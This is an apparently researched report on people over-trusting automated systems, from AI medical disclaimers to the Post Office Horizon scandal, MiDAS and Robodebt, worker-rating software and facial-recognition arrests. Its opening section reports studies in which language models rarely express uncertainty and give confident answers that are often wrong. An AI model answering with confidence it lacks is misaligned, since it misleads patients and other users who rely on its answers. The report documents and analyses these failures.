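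Disclaimers also disappeared across updates to the same model. In May 2024, GPT-4o gave one for 11.7% of mammograms. The August version did so for 1.7% and the November version for none. Some topics had hardly any disclaimers even in 2022. That year, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could also be dangerous.

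More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. The pattern may exist only because newer models are both more accurate and less likely to add a disclaimer.

The loss of these disclaimers may matter less than the percentages suggest. "I am not a doctor" is true whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot help a patient tell which, and experiments have not settled how much such general warnings change what people do. It would be more useful for a model to say when it is unsure of a particular answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise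 conclude, from studies published in 2023 and 2024, that models tend to answer confidently and cannot express uncertainty reliably.

These findings may not hold for the models people use in late 2026. The newest models in the disclaimer study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. This lag is common in AI research and has grown. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the best model tested in each of 12,526 papers with the best model available when the paper appeared, using an index of general capability. The average gap rose from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026. Counts from older models cannot show whether newer ones are better at expressing doubt, or are wrong less often but just as confident when they are wrong.

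### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their models should express uncertainty. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. They ranked possible responses from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats needless caveats as a fault.

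Both sets of rules let a model drop the standard medical disclaimer as long as it expresses doubt about the answers it is unsure of. The fall in disclaimers therefore does not show that the models break their developers' rules. The older findings of confident wrong answers come closer to showing a violation, but the models tested predate these versions of the rules.

Companies seem readier to publish rules for how their models should behave than evidence of what the models do. On average, companies in the transparency index earned 67% of the points for disclosing how they want their models to behave, but only 32% of the points for disclosing risks. A deployer who reads the rules could overestimate the model, because a rule about expressing doubt does not show how often the model follows it.

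### Why developers say less

Developers have a good reason to leave indiscriminate caveats out of a chatbot's answers, since such doubt can lead people to reject good advice, as it did in the experiment with medical questions. This does not justify omitting a known fault from the documentation, where a warning need not interrupt anyone's work.

A model's limitations also change with each version. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to its capabilities, training or safeguards. Updating it takes work because the engineers, safety staff and communications staff who hold the information often work separately. But all 13 companies in the transparency index already publish a change log, where they could report such changes. Customers also need to know which version they have. Someone who read that Epic's model had improved might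 not realise that their own hospital still ran the old one.

Some limitations are unknown when a product is released. Epic could not have given one alert threshold or false-alarm rate for every hospital, because both depend on the hospital's patients and practices. It could still publish the range across its test sites and tell each hospital to run its own test, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Workado had less excuse, because the students had published their results on non-academic text.

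Besides trade secrets and sales, companies have legal liability to consider. Wan and colleagues point out that publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits. Of the companies that declined to submit a report for the index, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit firms selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second reason is hard to accept because the three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses.

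## The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office has used in its branches since about 1999. It is conventional software, not AI; programmers wrote its rules, and it did not learn from data or make predictions. Its errors were programming faults, like the midnight fault in the warehouse, so engineers could trace each one to an exact cause once they looked, which is often impossible with a machine-learning model. The circumstances around the errors are still relevant to AI. The developer's staff knew of faults, most of the people who judged the output did not, and the people accused on the basis of that output could not get the records.

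Fujitsu developed Horizon and the Post Office deployed it. The decision-makers were the Post Office's investigators, contract managers and prosecutors, and later juries and judges. The affected people were mainly postmasters, who ran branches under contract, often alongside a small shop. They used Horizon every day but saw only what appeared at the counter.

### How money went missing on paper

Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Every four or five weeks the postmaster counted what was there, and if Horizon's figure was higher, the branch had a shortfall. Any bug that raised Horizon's figure could therefore create a shortfall when no money was missing.

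The High Court (2019) examined such bugs one by one in a case that about 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. One bug affected "outreach" branches, such as a van or village hall that the postmaster of a larger branch runs for half a day a week. In October 2015, the postmaster at Dalmellington recorded an £8,000 cash transfer to an outreach branch. An earlier forced log-out had left an unfinished process in the software's queue, so the software treated the transfer as incomplete and left the "enter" key active. The postmaster pressed it three more times, and each press recorded the transfer again.

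Horizon showed four transfers of £8,000, totalling £32,000, although only £8,000 had moved. The receiving branch therefore appeared to be £24,000 short.

Fujitsu later found 112 possible instances of this bug since 2010, 65 of them in the first year. In 108 cases, the Post Office had issued a correction or the postmaster had reversed the duplicate entry, which fixed the branch's accounts but not the bug. On the evidence before the court, no postmaster ultimately lost money because of this bug. Neither company knew it existed until late 2015, because its effects looked exactly like a postmaster entering a transfer twice by mistake.

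The judge's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 alleged faults, with effects between 1999 and 2018. At least five did not affect branch accounts. The two sides' expert witnesses agreed they had seen strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting discrepancies.

### Who knew, and when

Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses and gains, according to the first volume of the final report of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, also knew this or should have known. Yet throughout the life of the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams has left the evidence for this finding to a later volume, but documents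 from the litigation and the inquiry already show parts of it.

The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, could corrupt transfers of cash between positions in a branch. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that the underlying problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. As far as the High Court could tell, nobody told the postmasters. The Post Office argued that it corrected affected accounts in the ordinary course, but the judge said that this should have included telling postmasters about the bug.

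A different bug appeared in 2010 in the new version, Horizon Online. If a postmaster had a discrepancy at the end of an accounting period, cancelled a prompt to move it and then carried on in the same session, the discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen. It remained in the Post Office's central accounts, so the postmaster believed the branch had balanced, but the Post Office could see that it had not.

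Staff from both companies met about this bug in autumn 2010. Their *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes* (2023), now public, record that it had affected about 40 branches and involved about £20,000, and that nobody had yet told those branches. The notes list the risks if the bug became widely known: branches could lose confidence in Horizon, publicity could affect court cases in which postmasters disputed Horizon's data, and branches could gain "ammunition" to blame Horizon for later discrepancies. The group still recommended an option that involved explaining the problem to each branch, though it noted the risk of revealing that "Horizon can lose data".

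By February 2011, 62 branches were known to be affected, and the Post Office had lawyer-approved letters ready to send them. Emails published as *Receipts & Payments Issue* (Russell and Atkinson, 2011) show that managers then held the letters back. The head of branch accounting thought questions remained about what had happened in the branches, which was a reasonable ground for waiting, but he was also worried about the effect on future communications and "cases pending" at a time of press interest in Horizon. It is unclear from the emails whether the letters were ever sent. The Post Office did correct the accounts, but the judge knew of no occasion before July 2016 when it had acknowledged the bug.

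The Post Office also considered an outside investigation. Computer Weekly reports that a Post Office lawyer warned in 2010 that prosecutors would have to disclose such an investigation to defendants. The defence would then argue that the Post Office lacked confidence in Horizon and that continuing to prosecute was therefore an abuse of process. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes an internal report that gave other reasons against an investigation. According to the internal report, the Post Office believed in Horizon, but the accountancy firms would have added significant caveats, and defendants would have kept asking questions that the review could not answer. The Post Office seems to have believed in the system while also fearing what a review might find.

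Information about a fault could fail to reach Fujitsu even if nobody hid it. In the suspense account bug, figures left over from late 2010 reappeared in branch accounts a year later. One branch had a false loss of £9,799.88. The two worst-affected branches told the Post Office, which wrote off their discrepancies but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The bug returned the next year. A branch reported it to Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and engineers had found the cause by 28 February.

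### What postmasters and courts heard

Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Many have said the helpline made them feel they were the only ones with a problem. One postmistress, Mrs Stubbs, asked for an investigation, and the Post Office promised her MP a full one. In its 2019 judgment on postmasters' contracts in the *Post Office Group Litigation*, the High Court found that the investigation had apparently consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". The judge did not consider that an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

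The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 until autumn 2013. It used Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing, and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the prosecutor in every such case asserted or implied that the data was wholly reliable.

A rule of evidence made that assertion hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working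 correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not.

In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to challenge the presumption that a computer was working properly. The 2010 notes alone, which described a bug that made discrepancies disappear, might have been enough to shift the burden in a case about Horizon Online. But Fujitsu held the fault records, and a postmaster who could say only that the figures were wrong had no evidence to show the court. In Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

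Many defendants pleaded guilty without testing the Horizon evidence at trial. A conviction for theft from a post office would probably mean prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting might not, and Williams has little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to plead guilty to the lesser charge. Janine Powell refused to do so and was sentenced to 18 months in prison after a trial. Jacqueline McDonald, whose branch had called the helpline 256 times in the period before her audit, pleaded guilty to false accounting and later, on her barrister's advice, to theft. She was also sentenced to 18 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed both women's convictions in 2021.

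### Whether the presumption has changed

The presumption still applies. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on it and suggested that any reform should cover accounting systems like Horizon and automated fraud detection, but not text messages or breathalyser readings. In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment, hoping the government would offer an alternative. The government's alternative was a change to court procedure. Hansard records Baroness Kidron calling it a "quick fix" in March and asking how a defendant would make a case without proper access to the system.

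The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved draft rules on computer output for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. Members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working, because so many prosecutions now depend on digital records. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October. They left the parts on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged, so the new rules had apparently not yet been introduced.

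Restoring section 69 might have done less for postmasters than its supporters hope. The Post Office was already telling courts that Horizon was reliable, and a Fujitsu witness could have said the same under the old rule. But the prosecution would have had to present evidence of Horizon's reliability first, and the defence could then have challenged it. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* describes both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, partly because police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

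### The harm

The number of people who suffered from what the inquiry calls "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's data is, in its view, almost impossible to establish. Its main estimates, with its own reservations, are these:

| Harm | Estimate in Volume 1 | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions based on Horizon evidence | About 1,000 across the UK | Williams finds it difficult to be precise |
| Prosecutions without a conviction | 50 to 60 | Possibly more |
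| Suspensions over apparent shortfalls | Thousands | No exact figure; a "very significant number" led to termination |
| People eligible for redress | About 10,000 in mid-2025 | Likely to rise by hundreds or more |
| Suicides that families attribute to Horizon | 13: six former postmasters and seven others | No finding of cause, though a "real possibility"; there may be others |
| Witnesses who contemplated suicide | At least 59, of whom ten attempted it | Their own accounts of the cause |

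Some shortfalls were real, and Williams accepts that postmasters and their staff sometimes made mistakes. But the Post Office and Fujitsu now acknowledge that very many of the shortfalls that postmasters had to answer for did not exist. Volume 1 makes no findings about what happened in individual cases. The Post Office did not challenge the witnesses' accounts of their suffering, and the inquiry did not seek independent medical evidence for them.

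Repayments could ruin a family even when no one was prosecuted. Martin Griffiths ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, where the alleged shortfalls after 2009 may have reached £102,000. His parents contributed their savings of about £62,000, and he and his wife paid the rest from their own savings and income. The Post Office gave him notice in July 2013, two months after a robbery for which its investigator partly blamed him. He died by suicide that autumn.

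Others lost their homes, went bankrupt or could not find work with a conviction for dishonesty. Harjinder Butoy received a 39-month sentence and has not had a job since his release, although the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in 2021.

### Redress in late 2026

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published only Volume 1 of its final report. It says that the remaining volumes will come out together and that their size and complexity have affected the timetable. It is now giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. The fullest account of who knew what is therefore still unpublished, seven years after the High Court's judgment.

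The Post Office and the government run several redress schemes. Volume 1 of the Horizon inquiry's report made 19 recommendations, including paid legal advice for claimants, redress for close relatives and a permanent body to compensate people whom public bodies have wronged. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, says the redress process was still slow and adversarial in April 2026, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. Some postmasters have died without receiving full redress.

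Related cases also remain open. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department is reviewing those cases slowly. Convictions based on Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon, have begun to reach the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first of these appeals. According to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, police said on 30 November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects, and Fujitsu's financial contribution was apparently still unsettled that month.

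### Was non-disclosure the cause?

The Ministry of Justice attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, as the New Law Journal reported in January 2025. This explanation is largely persuasive for the criminal cases, because a jury that knew Horizon could show losses that had not occurred would have had an obvious reason to doubt that a shortfall proved theft.

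The Post Office's power to prosecute clearly mattered, since the same organisation was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The lawyer who feared an outside review was protecting his own employer's prosecutions. But independent prosecutors were not sufficient protection when they had the same misleading picture of the system. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, the public prosecuting authorities also charged postmasters based on Horizon data, and went on doing so for some years after 2013.

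Non-disclosure explains less of what happened to the thousands of people who never went to court. The Post Office held postmasters liable for shortfalls under their contracts, and those it suspected could usually return to work only by accepting the debt. It did not have to convince a judge, so neither the presumption nor the rules on disclosing evidence protected these postmasters. A postmaster who knew of the bugs could have disputed the shortfall, but the Post Office could still have ended the contract.

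Disbelieving postmasters' complaints was a separate failure. The Post Office knew about the complaints without Fujitsu's help, and hundreds of calls from one branch are evidence of a problem even if nobody has yet found a bug. Secrecy made the disbelief worse because each postmaster seemed to be an isolated case.

Over-trust, meaning an honest but mistaken belief, describes the juries and many defence lawyers better than the Post Office. Some Post Office staff probably did believe in Horizon. Others already knew of a bug and worried in writing about what it would do to pending cases, so more information would not have corrected their conduct.

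The table lists what disclosure might have achieved at five points. The third and fourth columns are judgements about what would have followed, not findings by the court or the inquiry.

| When | Possible disclosure | What it might have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1999 rollout | Fujitsu tells the Post Office and postmasters that Horizon can show false losses | Prosecutions with no evidence of theft beyond a shortfall | Liability under the contract, unless the Post Office changed its terms or practice |
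| By February 2006 | Branches hear about the Callendar Square bug | Payments by postmasters who could have traced a loss to a failed transfer | Shortfalls from other bugs |
| Autumn 2010 | Defendants in pending cases receive the notes on the mismatch bug | Some later convictions and guilty pleas | Earlier convictions, until an appeal |
| 2011–12 | The Post Office passes two branches' reports to Fujitsu | The return of the suspense account bug a year later | Nearly all the other harm |
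| Late 2015 | Claimants hear about the Dalmellington bug | Perhaps some of the litigation | Convictions and repayments already made |

The earliest disclosure would have been the most valuable, even though it was the least specific. In experiments, a general warning that a system can be wrong did not reliably change people's decisions. Such a warning could have done more in a criminal court, because a prosecutor has to prove guilt and a credible reason to doubt the computer puts its reliability in issue. It would also have covered faults that nobody had found. A postmaster in 2010 could have used a plain statement that Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened, even though no list of known bugs could have included the Dalmellington bug before 2015.

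## Other cases involving workers, claimants and suspects

In the Horizon case, the developer and the deployer both had evidence of faults, but postmasters and courts did not. Other organisations have known much less about their systems, or have known about a limitation and been told to allow for it. Houston's school district used scores it had never checked to end teachers' contracts. Police in several American cities arrested the wrong person after a face match, although the match often came with a written warning not to treat it as grounds for arrest.

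### Teachers' scores in Houston and Washington

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and divided each one by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district counted teachers as ineffective if the result was −2 or lower. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

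Nobody outside SAS could check a score, because SAS treated its code as a trade secret. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district neither verified the scores nor hired anyone else to. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The school district accepted that scores could be wrong but told teachers it would not recalculate an individual score. That would mean paying to rerun the whole district's analysis, and it might change every other teacher's result.

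Even a correctly calculated score could mislead. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers would score −2 or lower by chance. The teachers' expert pointed out that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 mean practically the same thing, although they put a teacher in different categories.

Principals had reason to act on low scores, whatever they thought of them, because the district judged principals partly on whether it met its goal for removing ineffective teachers. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing officer reviewed their scores. The district argued that a hearing officer could have disregarded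 the score, but the judge did not believe an officer would feel free to do so.

In May 2017, the judge allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they had no meaningful way to challenge a score. He compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine retested because the samples had been destroyed. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The judge did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong, and the case never reached trial.

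The two sides settled that October. The AFT, a national teachers' union, says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot independently test or challenge. The problem probably extended beyond Houston, since Education Week (2017) counted the suit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed across the country at about the same time.

In Washington, DC, the research firm Mathematica calculated value-added scores for about 440 of the district's 4,000 teachers. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that mistakes found in the calculations had given 22 teachers too low a rating for 2012–13 and 22 too high a rating. One in ten of the scored teachers had the wrong rating, but a check of the average rating might have missed this because the errors went in both directions. The district had fired one teacher as a result, and Education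 Week (2013) reported that it was trying to reinstate that person.

The error seems to have come to light because Mathematica found it. The district's head of personnel, Jason Kamras, then wrote to the teachers' union. Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings* quotes an email in which Kamras said the district had "made no mistakes" and blamed its vendor. The district may have made no arithmetic mistakes, but it had chosen to dismiss people using the vendor's figures. HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* reports that Kamras had also told the union that the district had not clearly communicated how to weight classroom observations, so it recalculated those scores as well.

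Recalculating the scores gave the dismissed teacher a chance to get the job back. Houston's policy was not to correct individual scores, so a teacher in the same position there could have stayed dismissed even after someone found the mistake.

### Drivers and couriers shut out of their apps

Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done. The drivers took Uber to court in the Netherlands, where the company said its software only flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team made the final decision. Its protocols required these employees to also look at other facts.

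In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the software alone had decided the three cases without details. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked those drivers for their account. The court accepted that a person had been involved in the fourth case because Uber had interviewed the driver first. A lower court had believed Uber about all its reviews, but the appeal court called them little more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers where one member advised the drivers' side.

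This is evidence of empty review, which is not quite the same as over-trust. The employees may have believed the flags, or may have had too little time or authority to question them. The court did not establish how often the software was wrong or whether these drivers had committed fraud. Uber refused to explain its fraud checks to the drivers because it said they were trade secrets and people could use the information to evade them. The court found a complete refusal disproportionate. In October 2023 it ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

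The decision left out cases where people have a real role but trust the software too much. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, since an algorithm can be crucial even when a person has the last word. By contrast, a collective claim brought in 2026 alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human involvement, according to the claimant's summary in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

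In Britain, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after the app's face check failed to recognise him. Uber Eats told him it had found "continued mismatches" between his selfies. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Microsoft, which supplied the technology, had previously admitted that its facial recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. Uber said its checks included "robust human review", but it is unclear how the reviewers assessed Manjang's photographs or whether they knew about this limitation.

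Manjang later got his account back. EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, a statement by Britain's equality regulator, says Uber Eats never fully explained why. The company had not told him about the process that led to his suspension or given him an effective way to challenge it. He filed his claim in October 2021, and Uber tried to have it struck out. The parties settled in March 2024, eight months before a 17-day hearing was due to start. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) notes that no tribunal therefore tested whether the software was racially biased.

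### Lawsuits over hiring and layoffs

Two American lawsuits could reveal more about how employers use automated rankings, but so far have produced mostly allegations. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of personnel software, in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools reject applicants disproportionately because of their race, age or disability. In May 2025 a federal court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. At that stage Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and did not have to prove that the tool discriminated.

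One alleged limitation of Workday's tools resembles the warehouse software's trouble with night shifts. According to ASE, an employers' association, the plaintiffs say that signals such as gaps in employment can stand in for disability. Someone who spent a year in hospital would then be ranked lower even though the software had no information about illness. A recruiter who saw only the ranking could not correct for this. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that the tools work this way.

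Much of the argument has been about who is legally responsible. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers who had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). HR Dive reports Workday's argument that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. Of two further rulings in 2026, Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the one in March had changed little, and the law firm Duane Morris stresses that the one in June was not a ruling on the merits.

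In July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees who had taken protected leave sued the company over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta used AI systems, activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted rankings to choose whom to lay off, without accounting for their leave. According to the complaint, quoted in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), people on leave cannot, by design, build up many of these scores. Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't* reports one plaintiff's claim that the system treated her leave as a gap in her use of AI tools.

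Suppose an employee completes ten tasks a month and spends half the year on medical leave. Her 60 tasks average ten a month over the six months she worked, but only five a month over the full year. A manager who sees "five" next to a colleague's "ten" and doesn't know about the leave would think she was half as productive.

Meta denies this, and told the court that human business leaders had made the decisions using documented, neutral criteria. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs on 17 July, finding that the employees had too little evidence that Meta had used AI because they "were not in the rooms where it happened". But he said the credibility of Meta's witnesses would need testing in arbitration, a private alternative to court. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* says he also found that the employees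 had raised "serious questions" about the merits.

The judge was more sceptical by 24 August. According to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026), he said he was not convinced from the record that the employees were likely to succeed. He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. No court has found that AI chose anyone for dismissal at Meta, or that managers trusted it too much.

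### A dismissal recommended by an AI shop manager

In 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent recommended dismissing a worker. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, so a person would have to turn such a recommendation into a dismissal.

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months relies on saved notes and summaries to keep track of earlier events. If the notes left out the agent's approval of an absence, the worker could look unreliable for following instructions. Andon Labs set up the agent itself and knows about this limitation, but many employers buying a finished product would not.

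It is not known whether the recommendation was wrong. A manager with a complete memory might have made the same one if the worker had performed badly. Judging whether anyone over-trusted the agent would require knowing whether the person reviewing its recommendation looked at the original messages and rotas or only at the agent's summary of them.

### Benefit debts in Michigan and Australia

Governments in Michigan and Australia used software that treated irregular earnings as if they were regular. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she was on benefits. The calculation is reliable only for people with steady earnings, but people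 who move in and out of work are more likely to claim benefits.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and could spread a worker's quarterly earnings across every week of the quarter. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many recipients had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts. If a claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any official looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

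The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported the results in 2018.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of roughly 63,000 findings were wrong. The most often quoted error rate, 93%, comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of the computer-only cases. A reversed finding means the agency could not support the accusation of fraud, though some of these people may still have been overpaid.

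Even when officials were involved, 44% of claimants were wrongly accused. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, or officials may simply have handled cases with better evidence to begin with.

Appeals, claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit in April 2015 revealed the scale of the problem. The agency continued to make computer-only findings until that August. It later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The refunds came too late for people who had already gone bankrupt. There is less public evidence about what senior officials knew in the first year, so it is hard to say how much of this was over-trust and how much was indifference to complaints.

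Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Its record is much fuller because a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Officials had long compared benefit records with tax data, and when the two didn't match, they had generally sought payslips or contacted an employer. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, often years later. If the person could not, it averaged their annual income and raised a debt.

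According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. The legal flaw affected every debt based on averaging alone, but some of these people may have owed something, and only their fortnightly records could show how much.

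Officials had received several warnings:

- In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers did not pass this on.
- From March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, other recipients could not use them.
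- In August 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion. The department left its advice in draft.

The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. The Solicitor-General had advised against the practice, and a test case in the Federal Court was ending in the recipient's favour. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

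Over-trust poorly describes the officials who had read the legal advice, as it did the Post Office staff who worried about pending prosecutions, but it fits many recipients better. The government's letters gave a precise sum, and people who had thrown away old payslips had no better figure of their own. Some paid because they assumed the department must have checked. If the letters had explained that the debt was calculated from an annual average, recipients would at least have known what to dispute.

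### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. It can return a list even if the suspect is not in the database. In the best-documented case, Detroit police were investigating a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A state police search returned Robert Williams as a possible match, and Detroit officers arrested him at home in front of his family in January 2020. The detective had received a report on the match with a notice in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for an arrest.

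This is evidence that non-disclosure is not the only cause of over-trust. The police also knew that the technology was unreliable. A few months after the arrest, Detroit's police chief estimated that it would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. The estimate was rough, but an officer who believed anything close to it would not have treated a match as proof.

More arrests followed, and an earlier one in New Jersey became known. The table lists five cases, with evidence that police had or could have obtained.

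| Person arrested | Alleged crime | Evidence pointing the other way | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Shoplifting and hitting a police car | He was about 30 miles away, sending money | 10 days |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Theft of watches | He had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft | About 30 hours |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Robbery and carjacking | She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described a pregnant suspect | About 11 hours |
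| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Indecent exposure | He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described | More than two days |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Bank fraud in North Dakota | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | More than five months |

In each case, prosecutors dropped the charges. The New York report also stated that the match was not enough for an arrest. In January 2025, the Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Some officers had written of a "100% match", although the software does not provide that certainty.

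Officers often sought confirmation, but in a way that could not provide much. The Detroit detective showed a line-up containing Robert Williams's driving licence photograph to a security contractor, who had not seen the theft and had only watched the same footage. The contractor picked Williams. Because the software selects people who resemble the person in the picture, a witness is likely to pick the person it selected, even if that person is innocent. The detective then had what looked like two pieces of evidence, but both relied on the same resemblance. A radiologist who consults an AI may similarly count the same shadow twice.

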